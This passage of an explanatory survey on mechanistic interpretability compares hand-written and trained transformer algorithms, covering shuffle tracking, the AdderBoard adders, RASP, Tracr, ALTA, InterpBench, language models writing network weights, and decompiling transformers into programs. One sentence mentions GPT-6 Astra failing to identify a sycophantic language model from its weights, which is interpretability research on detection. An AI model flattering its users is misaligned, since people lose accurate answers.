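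We could also tell the two models apart by removing what layer 1 writes in rows 1 to 3. The trained model would lose its pairs, but the model from the proof would still work.

With lists of ten items, the trained model's average squared error was about 0.00015. An identical model with a causal mask scored about 2.5, the same as guessing. Alur and colleagues prove that more layers can't help the masked model, because every reordering moves at least one item to an earlier place, and a causal mask prevents earlier rows from using later ones. Adding blank tokens to the end of the input solves this, because the model can write the restored list there. Alur and colleagues give explicit weights for this version too.

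### Two algorithms for tracking a shuffle

In the list task, training produced a mirror image of the construction. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and report the order of the objects after each one. Each training sequence had 100 rearrangements. Some models learned one algorithm and others learned a second, with different weaknesses.

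They worked out what probes and interventions should show for each of four candidate algorithms. A sequential algorithm would apply one rearrangement per layer, and a parallel one would finish in a fixed number of layers. They found no evidence of either in the trained models, each of which resembled one of the other two candidates.

Like the weighted-automaton construction by Rizvi and colleagues, the associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements so that each layer covers twice as many as the last. Seven layers therefore cover 128 rearrangements.

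The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the final order. Every rearrangement is a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The model can find the final order's parity by counting the odd rearrangements, which takes a fixed number of layers. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three. The model then works out which remaining order is correct by doubling, as in the associative algorithm.

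Li and colleagues tested for these algorithms by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restoring the original internal vectors for every position up to some point, one layer at a time. With the associative algorithm, information about the first rearrangement has moved further along the sequence in each later layer, so the part that needs restoring grows exponentially with depth. Models that use parity have a middle region where restoring the vectors recovers part of the answer but leaves its parity wrong. Other signs agreed with this test:

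| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read parity | Never, or only in the final layer | In early layers, before the full order |
| Early heads that attend mainly to odd rearrangements | None found | At least two |
| What the model learns first | Parity and order together | Parity |
| As sequences get longer | Parity and order fail at the same length | Order fails first |

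The models that used the associative algorithm generally worked on longer sequences and reached a lower loss. In one experiment, five models trained on sequences of gradually increasing length all had perfect accuracy at 25 rearrangements. Only the ones that turned out to use the associative algorithm extended to 50.

Which algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had already trained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference, but changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned.

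Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm, went on to learn the parity-associative one. Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative algorithm. Predicting random tokens first had no effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

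The evidence for two families of algorithm is stronger than the evidence for two exact mechanisms. Li and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how the parity-associative models combine the information that parity doesn't cover. This step seemed brittle, and the models represented that information differently from run to run. A full specification would have to define this step, and one version might not fit every model.

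These models also trained specifically on rearrangements. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on four tiers of state-tracking problems. None reliably solved the third tier, which covers problems as complex as rearranging three objects. A language model may therefore be able to learn either algorithm without already using it.

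### The smallest transformers that add

Ten-digit addition has many recorded solutions, both hand-written and trained, because of a contest called AdderBoard. It began in 2026, when Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could do the task. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then competed to use fewer parameters, with separate rankings for trained and hand-set weights.

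| | Hand-coded | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Early figures | 36 | 311 |
| Leaderboard in April 2026 | 10 | 62 |

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), co-written by Anthropic's language model Claude, had already described a trained model with 57 parameters in March. The model got all 10,010 test sums right. The leaderboard's best trained entries and its ten-parameter hand-coded entry are equally accurate.

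To qualify, a transformer must have self-attention, write its answer one token at a time and get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right. The surrounding code must not do any of the addition. Trained entries may use any training method that also works for other problems.

The parameter counts depend heavily on which numbers the rules include. AdderBoard counts a shared number once, however many times the model uses it, and ignores fixed position codes. MicroAdder's count of 57 therefore excludes ten frozen values that encode positions. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest, in which frozen parameters and most stored constants count. If all ten values counted, MicroAdder would have 67 parameters.

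*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives several parameter counts for the 36-parameter adder. Counting every non-zero entry gives 95, and leaving out identity matrices gives 36. Reusing one coordinate would reduce this to 28, and further changes to the architecture and the counting rules could bring it to about 12. A difference of a few parameters between two adders may therefore reflect how the parameters were counted more than the difficulty of addition.

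This adder keeps a running total of what it still has to write, rather than adding column by column or computing carries. It gets the place values from ALiBi, a position method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With the right slope, each step away changes the attention weight by a factor of ten. For 27 + 48, the total starts at 75. The largest digit that fits in the tens place is 7, which leaves 5 for the units.

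Attention returns an average, but the model needs a sum, so another head writes a number that shrinks in the same proportion as the average. The model scales the candidate digits by this number before comparing them with the total. The total can have 11 digits, too many for ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the model uses double precision. The author doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable.

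The trained adders that people have examined work differently. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes a one-layer model that computes each digit of the answer in a separate stream, using different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. MicroAdder reads numbers from the ones digit upwards, uses positions to decide which digits to attend to, and needs two feed-forward units to detect carries. Zarechnev and Claude report that it passes carries through the digits it has already written, and that this method appeared only when they made the model reuse one matrix for three purposes.

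The two rankings don't show which algorithm a model uses. One hand-coded entry keeps a running total, while several others align digits and detect carries. Two models with the same number of parameters can use different algorithms, and a large trained model can use the same algorithm as a tiny hand-coded one but spread it over more weights.

The rankings do show which small solutions training can reach. Zarechnev and Claude call the difference in size between hand-coded and trained models a discoverability gap. They compared their trained model with hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters, and it was 1.4 times as large as the biggest of them. It is 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter model. This last ratio is temporary, because it compares the smallest models of each kind found so far.

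The trained model's parameter count also depends on human work. Zarechnev and Claude reduced a 242-parameter model to 57 in twelve steps, often by finding redundancy in the trained weights and building it into the next design. They placed the digits on an arc, kept digits and positions in separate parts of the stream, and forced several matrices to be equal, so much of the solution was in the design before training began. Training on more long carries raised the success rate from about one run in ten to three out of three for a 74-parameter version.

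### Random weights with learned encodings

People who design these small adders choose most of the encoding and let training set the remaining weights. Zhong and Andreas (2024) did the reverse in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They fixed all the attention and feed-forward weights at random values and trained only the token embeddings, position codes and unembedding. If such a model succeeds, training must have found an encoding that lets the random layers do the task.

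They tried four tasks with two-layer models. The retrieval task lists markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker and asks for its value. The table gives accuracy for models with 1,024 or 16 dimensions, as the median of ten runs:

| Task | Random layers, 1,024 | All weights trained, 1,024 | Random layers, 16 | All weights trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
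| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Bracket balancing | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

Width matters because a large random matrix gives high scores to some pairs of directions and low scores to others, and training can place encodings along the useful ones. Zhong and Andreas found that the internal vectors stayed in a small part of the available space. A model with only 16 dimensions has far fewer useful directions available.

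Some of these models had familiar mechanisms. In the retrieval task, each value in layer 1 attended to the marker just before it, and in layer 2 the repeated marker attended to the correct value, as in the previous-token specification. In modular addition, the number embeddings formed circles, and two measures of the model's behaviour suggested the "clock" algorithm. Training had changed only the encodings, but someone who saw these signs might conclude that it had written the algorithm into the attention layers.

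The embeddings and the unembedding also have different roles. Training only the unembedding gave 27.3 per cent accuracy on ten-digit addition, while training only the token embeddings and position codes gave 100 per cent. Modular addition needed both to be trained. With only one trained, the model got some training examples right but almost none of the new ones.

Training only the encodings is enough for some simple algorithms, but it works less well on some other tasks. Zhong and Andreas gave narrower models a large table of arbitrary facts to memorise. The fully trained model stored 2.9 bits per trainable parameter, while the one with random inner layers stored only 0.4. Models with random inner layers could also write grammatical stories, but the stories made little sense, and the models had to be much wider than fully trained ones to match their loss.

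The raw query-key product in one of these models is a random matrix, so a specification's pattern can appear only in tables of scores between tokens or positions, like those for the two induction specifications.

### What a failed match can mean

When a trained model doesn't match the specification, often the easiest explanation to check is that it runs the same algorithm but encodes the variables along different directions. To test this, the researcher can rewrite the weights in terms of tokens and positions or fit a restricted alignment map. If the predicted pattern then appears and interventions have the predicted effects, only the layout in the specification was wrong.

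If the pattern is still missing, the model may use a different mechanism that gives the same answers. The trained list model does this, and a researcher could identify its mechanism by writing out the version that copies items up to the labels and testing which layer-1 outputs matter.

It is easier to detect that a trained model uses a different algorithm from the expected one when the two algorithms produce different errors. A shuffle-tracking model that still gets parity right after it starts getting the order wrong is unlikely to use the purely associative algorithm. A model that adds by passing carries from digit to digit should have trouble with different sums from one that keeps a running total in a single number, because that number eventually runs out of precision.

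Some tasks, such as the bracket task, have too many possible solutions to write each one out by hand. A researcher can instead test a property that every correct solution must share. If a bracket model works at every length, inserting a matched pair before the final bracket must leave its prediction unchanged, whatever its attention pattern. Repeated insertions can therefore expose a flawed mechanism before anyone has identified it.

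## Compilers and language models that write the weights

Writing even one algorithm as weights by hand takes a lot of work, let alone several rival algorithms. With a compiler, the researcher can instead write a few lines of code in a small language, and the compiler chooses the encodings, buffers and matrices.

### Counting tokens in RASP

The best-known language for this is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (numbered from 0), and builds new sequences from them with three kinds of operation. Elementwise operations do arithmetic or logic at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which gives an attention pattern. "Aggregate"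 averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.

This program makes a histogram, which shows at each position how often that position's token occurs in the input. The input has to begin with a start token.

```
chosen = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share  = aggregate(chosen, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
count  = 1 / share - 1
```

For each position, the first line marks every position with the same token, plus the start token. The second line averages a sequence that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. If a token occurs w times, the average is 1/(w + 1), and the third line turns this back into w. The input start, a, b, a gives:

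| Token | Marked positions | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 0, 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | 0, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The size of the transformer can also be predicted from the program. Each aggregate becomes an attention head, in a later layer than anything it depends on. Each elementwise operation goes into the first feed-forward layer that has its inputs. The histogram therefore needs one layer with one head. Without a start token, it needs two heads, because the program has to use an ordinary position as its reference point and check separately whether that position holds the token it is counting.

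A "double histogram" counts how many distinct tokens appear as often as the current one. For the sequence a, a, a, b, b, c, c, d, e, f after a start token, the answer is 1 at each a, 2 at each b and c, and 3 at d, e and f. In layer 1, one head counts each token and another finds its first appearance. A head in layer 2 then counts the first appearances of tokens that have the same count as the current one. This step must come after layer 1 because it uses the counts computed there.

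These sizes are upper bounds, since a different program might need fewer layers or heads. RASP doesn't predict how wide the residual stream has to be.

### RASP programs and trained transformers

Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks and compared their attention with the programs' selections. They also trained smaller models to see whether the predicted size was larger than necessary.

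| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Best accuracy | Attention matches the program | Average accuracy with one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2, 1 | 99.99% | Partly | 23.1% |
| Histogram, start token | 1, 1 | 100% | Yes | – |
| Histogram, no start token | 1, 2 | 99.97% | No | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58% | No | 40.5% |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96% | No | 99.0% |
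| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 95.99% | No | 84.0% |
| Check brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.67% | No | 96.9% |
| Check brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.85% | No | 98.8% |

The predicted sizes were large enough for high accuracy on every task. For reversal and the double histogram, removing a layer greatly reduced accuracy, and doubling the number of heads didn't restore it. Sorting hardly needed its second layer. The RASP program for sorting works with any alphabet, but the trained models only had to handle the small, fixed one in their training data. The one-layer models attended fairly evenly to the whole input and seem to have learned a bucket sort, which counts how many times each letter occurs and uses the counts to work out which letter belongs at each place.

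Only the histogram task with a start token produced a clear match in attention. In the reversal task, the second layer attended to the opposite end of the input, as it does in the program. The program's first layer attends evenly to all positions to compute the input's length, but the trained model's first layer put more weight on the last position, whose position code also reveals the length.

Weiss and colleagues then trained models on the double histogram, sorting and frequency tasks with an added penalty for departing from the program's attention pattern. All three models were over 99 per cent accurate and learned attention patterns similar to those in the programs. Transformers can therefore carry out these programs, but they didn't learn the same patterns when trained on the answers alone.

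### From program to weights with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues' own compiler produces a plan of heads and layers but no weights. Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe in *Tracr*, also fills in the weights. One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
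```

For x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

| Step | What Tracr does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Graph | Traces which operations depend on which | "fraction" depends on "is_x", which depends on the tokens |
| 2. Value ranges | Lists every value that each variable could take | With up to three positions, "fraction" can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1 |
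| 3. Components | Translates each operation separately | "is_x" becomes a feed-forward layer, and "fraction" becomes an attention head |
| 4. Layers | Places each operation after the ones it depends on | The feed-forward layer comes before the head |
| 5. Residual stream | Gives each variable its own block throughout the network | "is_x" and "fraction" get one coordinate each |
| 6. Weights | Splits the query-key and value-output products into separate matrices and fits them to a standard transformer | Four matrices for the head |

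The second step is possible because the vocabulary and input length have fixed limits. In the fourth step, Tracr uses rules of thumb to run operations in parallel, so the compiled transformer can be deeper than necessary. This transformer has two layers but uses only the first layer's feed-forward part and the second layer's attention. Its stream has 14 coordinates, and 12 of them hold the input embeddings.

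A compiled head normally gives a score of 100 to the positions that the program selects and 0 to the others. The start token gets 50, so it receives almost no attention unless the program selects nothing. For counting, the start token gets 100, like the selected positions.

Tracr can't combine two selections with "or", as the first line of the histogram does, so it has a ready-made component for counting. If a head added the scores of two selections, a position that met both conditions would get 200 and one that met only one would get 100. Softmax would then give the position with 100 almost no weight. A programmer can get around this by storing each pair of values as a single variable, but two variables with 50 values each would then need 2,500 coordinates.

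Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, uneven attention across the selected positions, and the probability outputs that language models need. Lindner and colleagues could still compile programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, after rewriting a few of the programs.

### A hash function that Tracr couldn't handle

SHA-2 is a family of hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, scrambled fingerprint. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes an attempt to compile one of them, SHA-256, into a transformer with Tracr. The author had already written SHA-256 in RASP and reworked it to fit Tracr's restrictions. SHA-256 processes 512 bits at a time, but on sequences longer than about 400 positions, the compiled transformer's numbers became so inaccurate that its 0s and 1s were indistinguishable.

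The post doesn't identify the cause, but counting is one operation that becomes more sensitive to error as the input grows. The histogram's share is 1/400 for a token that occurs 399 times and 1/401 for one that occurs 400 times. These shares differ by about 0.000006, so a feed-forward layer that converts them into whole numbers magnifies any error in the attention about 160,000 times.

The author then set the weights by hand, storing each bit as a single number in its own buffer. The position code is a single sine and cosine pair that completes a circle in 1,000 positions. This code needs a very large multiplier to separate neighbouring positions, and the post uses ten billion.

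The network is built from small operations that are easy to check but use a great many layers. In the post's code, an "exclusive or" of two bits takes 13 attention and feed-forward steps in a row, including several that only clear buffers. A single feed-forward layer could compute it as

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

To add two 32-bit numbers, the network repeats the carrying step 32 times, because it cannot stop early when nothing is left to carry. One addition takes 784 steps. The construction is valid, but no trained model with only a few dozen layers would satisfy it as a specification.

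### What happens when compiled variables have to share space

Tracr reserves a separate block of the residual stream for every variable in every layer, including layers that don't use it. To see what happens when variables have to share directions, Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled transformer's layers and trained a single matrix W to compress the residual stream. Each layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. The loss penalised wrong answers and any difference from the uncompressed model's output at each layer.

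The program that computes the fraction of x's shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, the token "x", "is_x" and "fraction" mostly had their own directions, while the position codes shared theirs. The directions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program only needs to distinguish "x" from other tokens. The directions for "x" and "is_x" overlapped, as expected, since they hold nearly the same information.

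The result was more surprising for a sorting program, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and moves the token to the matching position in the output. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compiled model stored as a one-hot code and the compressed model seemed to store as a single number.

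The encoding changed even though the layers were frozen and the loss penalised the change. A transformer whose weights are all trained is much less constrained, so it could easily carry out the specified steps with different encodings.

### Known answers for testing interpretability tools

Compiled weights are easier to read than trained ones because most entries are zero and each coordinate belongs to a known variable. Attention is also much sharper. Tracr scores selected positions 100 points above the others, a far larger gap than those in Gemma 2B's heads. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream before testing an interpretability tool, so that the tool can't succeed just by reading individual coordinates.

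When a tool reports which heads and connections in a compiled transformer carry out a task, researchers can count how many it missed and how many it wrongly included. Lindner and colleagues report that another team had already used Tracr to evaluate an automatic circuit finder.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 small transformers meant to look more natural than compiled ones. Their weights are learned by training them to implement circuits from Tracr. The training requires that an interchange intervention on a component in the circuit change the output as the program predicts, and that components outside the circuit not affect the output. An earlier training method without this second requirement didn't reliably produce the intended circuits.

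On these models, the circuit finder ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. The difference between ACDC and a faster method, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, was not statistically significant.

Each model implements only one algorithm, so a good score doesn't show that a tool would work on a language model that does many things. But *InterpBench* argues that a tool that can't find the right circuits in these models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about compiled models, because some tools might depend on features that only real models have. This objection is weaker for *InterpBench* because its models are trained, though they are still very small.

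### Programs that transformers can run but don't learn

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that support loops, which Tracr programs don't have, by giving every layer the same weights. Each layer is then one pass through the loop, and a program can stop when a chosen variable indicates that it has finished.

One ALTA program computes parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own bit. On every pass, the next unfinished position combines its bit with the result on its left:

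| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last position now holds 0, because the string has an even number of 1s.

ALTA writes each feed-forward layer as a list of rules, such as "if the position on the left has finished with a 1 and this unfinished position holds a 0, change the 0 to a 1". Each rule uses one hidden unit. To recognise 10,000 five-letter words, ALTA would need 10,000 rules, while a lookup table for every combination of letters would need almost 12 million entries.

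This makes much larger programs practical. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that solves all of SCAN, a set of tasks that involve turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

They also studied why training often fails to find programs like these. In the parity experiments, the training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings had 21 to 40. They compared two versions of the looping program with one that counts all the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd. The full programs worked on every test string. Shaw and colleagues then removed every rule and condition that made no difference on the training strings, which left a minimal version of each program:

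| Program | Where its minimal version works |
|---|---|
| Loop, finding the left neighbour by absolute position | Only up to the training length |
| Loop, finding the left neighbour by relative position | At every length |
| Count and look up | On longer strings, if they have no more 1s than the training strings |

The counting program fails because no training string has, say, 25 ones, so the training data doesn't determine the lookup entry for 25. Shaw and colleagues prove that if a program isn't minimal for its training data, some of its compiled weights can change without affecting any training prediction. If the program is minimal, the compiled weights are a local optimum when only one weight changes at a time, though training may never reach them.

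To test this, they recorded the variables while each program ran on the training strings. They then kept the compiled attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers to reproduce the recorded values. These models failed in the same places as the minimal programs. The model could therefore learn the relative-position loop at every length if it was trained on every intermediate step.

Transformers trained only on strings and their answers behaved like the minimal counting program. They could handle somewhat longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than they had seen.

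*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defined RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for models with a causal mask, to study length generalisation. Shaw and colleagues cite its hypothesis that transformers favour the simplest RASP program that fits the training data. If the simplest program were the one with the fewest ALTA rules, the hypothesis would predict the wrong result for parity. The minimal relative-position loop has 7 rules and the minimal counting program has 31, but training favoured the behaviour of the program that needs the fewest layers.

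The results for SCAN were similar. The minimal version of the SCAN program solves even the hardest test sets, so the training data is enough to determine a general solution. But the program can need 512 layers, and transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on the answers alone did poorly on new kinds of commands, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers.

### Networks written by language models

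Language models can now design an algorithm and write the weights themselves. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch. For three simplified Atari games, Astra wrote each network's weights, about 20,000 of them, in a single reply without running the network. These were feed-forward networks with no attention.

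Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, lists their average scores over 1,000 games next to those of networks that Takehi and colleagues had trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method:

| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Astra's networks also beat PPO networks trained for 100 million steps.

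Astra used Python to write a larger network, with 1.5 million weights, for Go on a 9-by-9 board. The version it wrote without running the network won 54 to 55 per cent of its games against each of two small PPO networks. When Takehi and colleagues let Astra run the network up to 50 times while writing it, the resulting version won 81 to 84 per cent. Against a PPO network of the same size trained on 20.5 million games, the first version won 26 to 43 per cent and the second won 70 to 79 per cent.

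Maier mainly objects that these results don't show that Astra understands weights produced by training. Astra designed a program and then turned it into weights. In Breakout, the program works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. In Go, it tracks how many empty points surround each group of stones and which groups are about to be captured. Maier accepts that turning such a program into weights is a real ability, but would have liked a comparison with the same program written as ordinary code. Takehi and colleagues also tested only one network for each game and, in Go, only one for each limit on running the network.

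In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) adds that people already knew how to write simple programs as networks, and gives the AdderBoard contest as an example.

Other experiments by Takehi and colleagues did involve trained weights. According to Maier, Astra used a method published by Elhage and colleagues to identify every head that copies tokens in three small language models, with no false positives. It failed all four times it tried to identify a sycophantic language model from the weights alone. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra used different techniques in different experiments. It read the raw numbers without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and it used Python in every experiment on a language model.

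Astra's best-known result came from editing a language model rather than writing one. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra found a direction in the residual stream associated with these loops and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights so that two layers counteracted it. Accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) kept Astra's direction but chose the changes with a standard optimisation method. The edited model was about as accurate, with an eighth as many weights changed. Neither edit required an account of how Qwen does mathematics, so people can greatly improve a model's ability without knowing how it works.

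In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 write a handwritten-digit classifier with 5,994 weights. The rules allowed hand-drawn filters but no fitting or automated search. Claude had 50 attempts and saw the training loss, the accuracy and a table of errors after each one. In three runs, the best networks classified 88 to 91 per cent of the test images correctly.

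The networks used line detectors and digit templates, much like image recognition systems from the 1990s. Claude also used 22 to 27 of the attempts in each run to take measurements on the training images, and later rebuilt the classifier from those measurements. In the best run, accuracy had reached 83 per cent by attempt 18 and was 89 per cent after the rebuild at attempt 31. So some of the information in these weights comes from data, even without gradient descent.

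In *Don't Train It, Write It*, an AI agent writes modules that are added to a language model whose own weights stay frozen. The agent's design shows how these modules work, but nothing new about the mechanisms the language model learned in training.

### What cheap weights change for testing

When weights are easy to write, a researcher can build several rival specifications and find a test that distinguishes them before examining the trained model. For example, with the input c, a, b, removing what layer 1 writes at "c" should affect the two ways of sorting differently. The RASP program uses layer 1 to store each letter's place in the output, so the removal should spoil the third output, where "c" belongs. In a bucket sort, each position works out its output from its own copy of the letter counts, so the removal should spoil the first output, because "c" is in the first position. The researcher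 can check these predictions on both hand-written models, then try the removal on the trained one.

With many candidates, one is also more likely to match by chance, so the final test needs new inputs. A match is weaker evidence if an AI agent read the trained weights before writing the specification.

When a compiler or a language model writes the weights, the researcher still has to compare the specification with the trained model by finding where the trained model stores each variable, allowing for changes of basis and checking that the model uses what it stores. A compiler also needs a program to start from. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody can write one as an explicit program in any language.

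## Recovering a program from trained weights

Recovering a program from a transformer's weights would show whether trained transformers contain short programs, without anyone having to guess the right one first.

### Reversing a compiler

Compiled transformers are the easiest place to start, because researchers already have the program behind the weights. One approach is to train a second network to translate weights into programs, which takes many examples of weights paired with their programs. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a post on LessWrong, explains an easy way to get these pairs by generating random RASP programs and turning each one into weights with the compiler Tracr. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) cites three projects from 2023 and 2024 that tried to recover programs from Tracr's output.

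A method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones. A network that learns from Tracr's output can succeed by learning Tracr's conventions, such as separate blocks and very sharp attention, but training follows none of them. A decompiler that relies on Tracr's one-hot codes could fail even on the compressed sorting program, which seemed to have lost one of them. Random programs may also be very different from the ones that training produces.

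Huang and colleagues instead worked on transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. Their method rewrites the whole transformer as a very long program without using a learned translator, then deletes as much of the program as possible.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The method applies to models like GPT-2, which add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The programs are in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). In D-RASP, "select" gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, "aggregate" applies softmax to the scores, as a real attention head does, and "project" turns a variable into scores for the next token.

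Every program starts with two variables, the one-hot token and the one-hot position. The residual stream is a sum of their embeddings, so multiplying out a layer-1 head's attention score gives four terms. With A as the head's query-key product, W_E as the token embeddings and W_P as the position codes, they are:

| Query | Key | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | W_Eᵀ A W_E |
| Token | Position | W_Eᵀ A W_P |
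| Position | Token | W_Pᵀ A W_E |
| Position | Position | W_Pᵀ A W_P |

Each term becomes a "select" line. The head's output also splits into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions, which the program keeps as separate variables. The matrices are tables of tokens and positions, like those that distinguish the two induction specifications. The feed-forward layer becomes a function that takes all the variables as input and returns a new one. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program.

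The result resembles a disentangled transformer, but here the separate blocks exist only in the description. The model itself is an ordinary one.

Layer normalisation would make all these variables depend on one another, so Huang and colleagues replace its standard deviation with a constant and assume this barely changes the model's outputs. Under that assumption, they prove that the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. They cite earlier work in which trained language models lost little performance after fine-tuning to satisfy this condition.

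The exact program is far too long to read. If a model has four heads per layer and each feed-forward layer is split into functions of one variable, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 2,000 at the start of the fourth layer. Each head in that layer then needs a "select" line for every pair of variables, which is 4 million lines per head. The whole program takes 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

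### Deleting most of the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through it with a learned constant. Training rewards closed gates and penalises any change in the model's output probabilities. It also sets the constants that stand in for the standard deviations. The pruning starts with connections between whole components, moves on to paths through several components, and ends with single terms in the attention scores, so nobody has to write out all 16 million lines.

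The next step is to try replacing each remaining matrix with a simple one from a library, such as the identity matrix, which matches equal values, or a shifted identity matrix, which matches neighbouring positions. The library also has functions that can replace feed-forward layers, such as one that writes a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. A replacement stays only if the program still agrees closely enough with the model.

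In the published programs, the library replaced 34 per cent of the "select" operations, 30 per cent of the "project" operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward ones. The pruning is automatic, but the researchers had to interpret the remaining operations by looking at heat maps and sample inputs and outputs.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line one shrank to the same three lines:

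```
a1         = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
logits1    = project(a1, to the same token)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

For the input "start, o, b, r, o, separator", the first line averages the six one-hot tokens, which gives "o" a value of 1/3 and "b" and "r" 1/6 each. The second line turns these fractions into scores and leaves out the special tokens, so "o" gets the highest score.

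### The copying program, line by line

Another task is to copy a list in which no item appears twice. After start, 7, 2, 9, separator, the model should write 7, 2, 9, end. Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a two-layer model with one head per layer. The notation here is simplified, and it omits the rules for special tokens:

```
1. s1         = select(query: position, key: position, key = query - 1)
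2. a1         = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2         = select(query: token, key: a1, key = query)
4. a2         = aggregate(s2, token)
5. logits1    = project(a2, to the same token)
6. logits2    = constant scores that favour "end"
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the model has just written the first 7 and must now write 2. Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at every position:

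| Position | Token | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | start |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | separator | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | separator |

Line 3 compares the current token, 7, with these stored tokens and finds a match at position 3. Line 4 copies the token at that position, 2, and line 5 gives 2 a high score. At the separator, a special rule makes the program retrieve the first item of the list. After the last item, 9, the match leads to the separator, which isn't a valid answer, so the constant in line 6 determines the output and the model writes "end".

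This is the previous-token specification. Line 2 copies tokens and line 3 compares tokens, so the program has no pointer. The library contained both matrices the algorithm needs, which might have influenced the result. But when Huang and colleagues skipped the library and only simplified and rounded the trained matrices, the same diagonal patterns were visible. The final program matched the model on 94 per cent of inputs.

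### Results on 28 tasks

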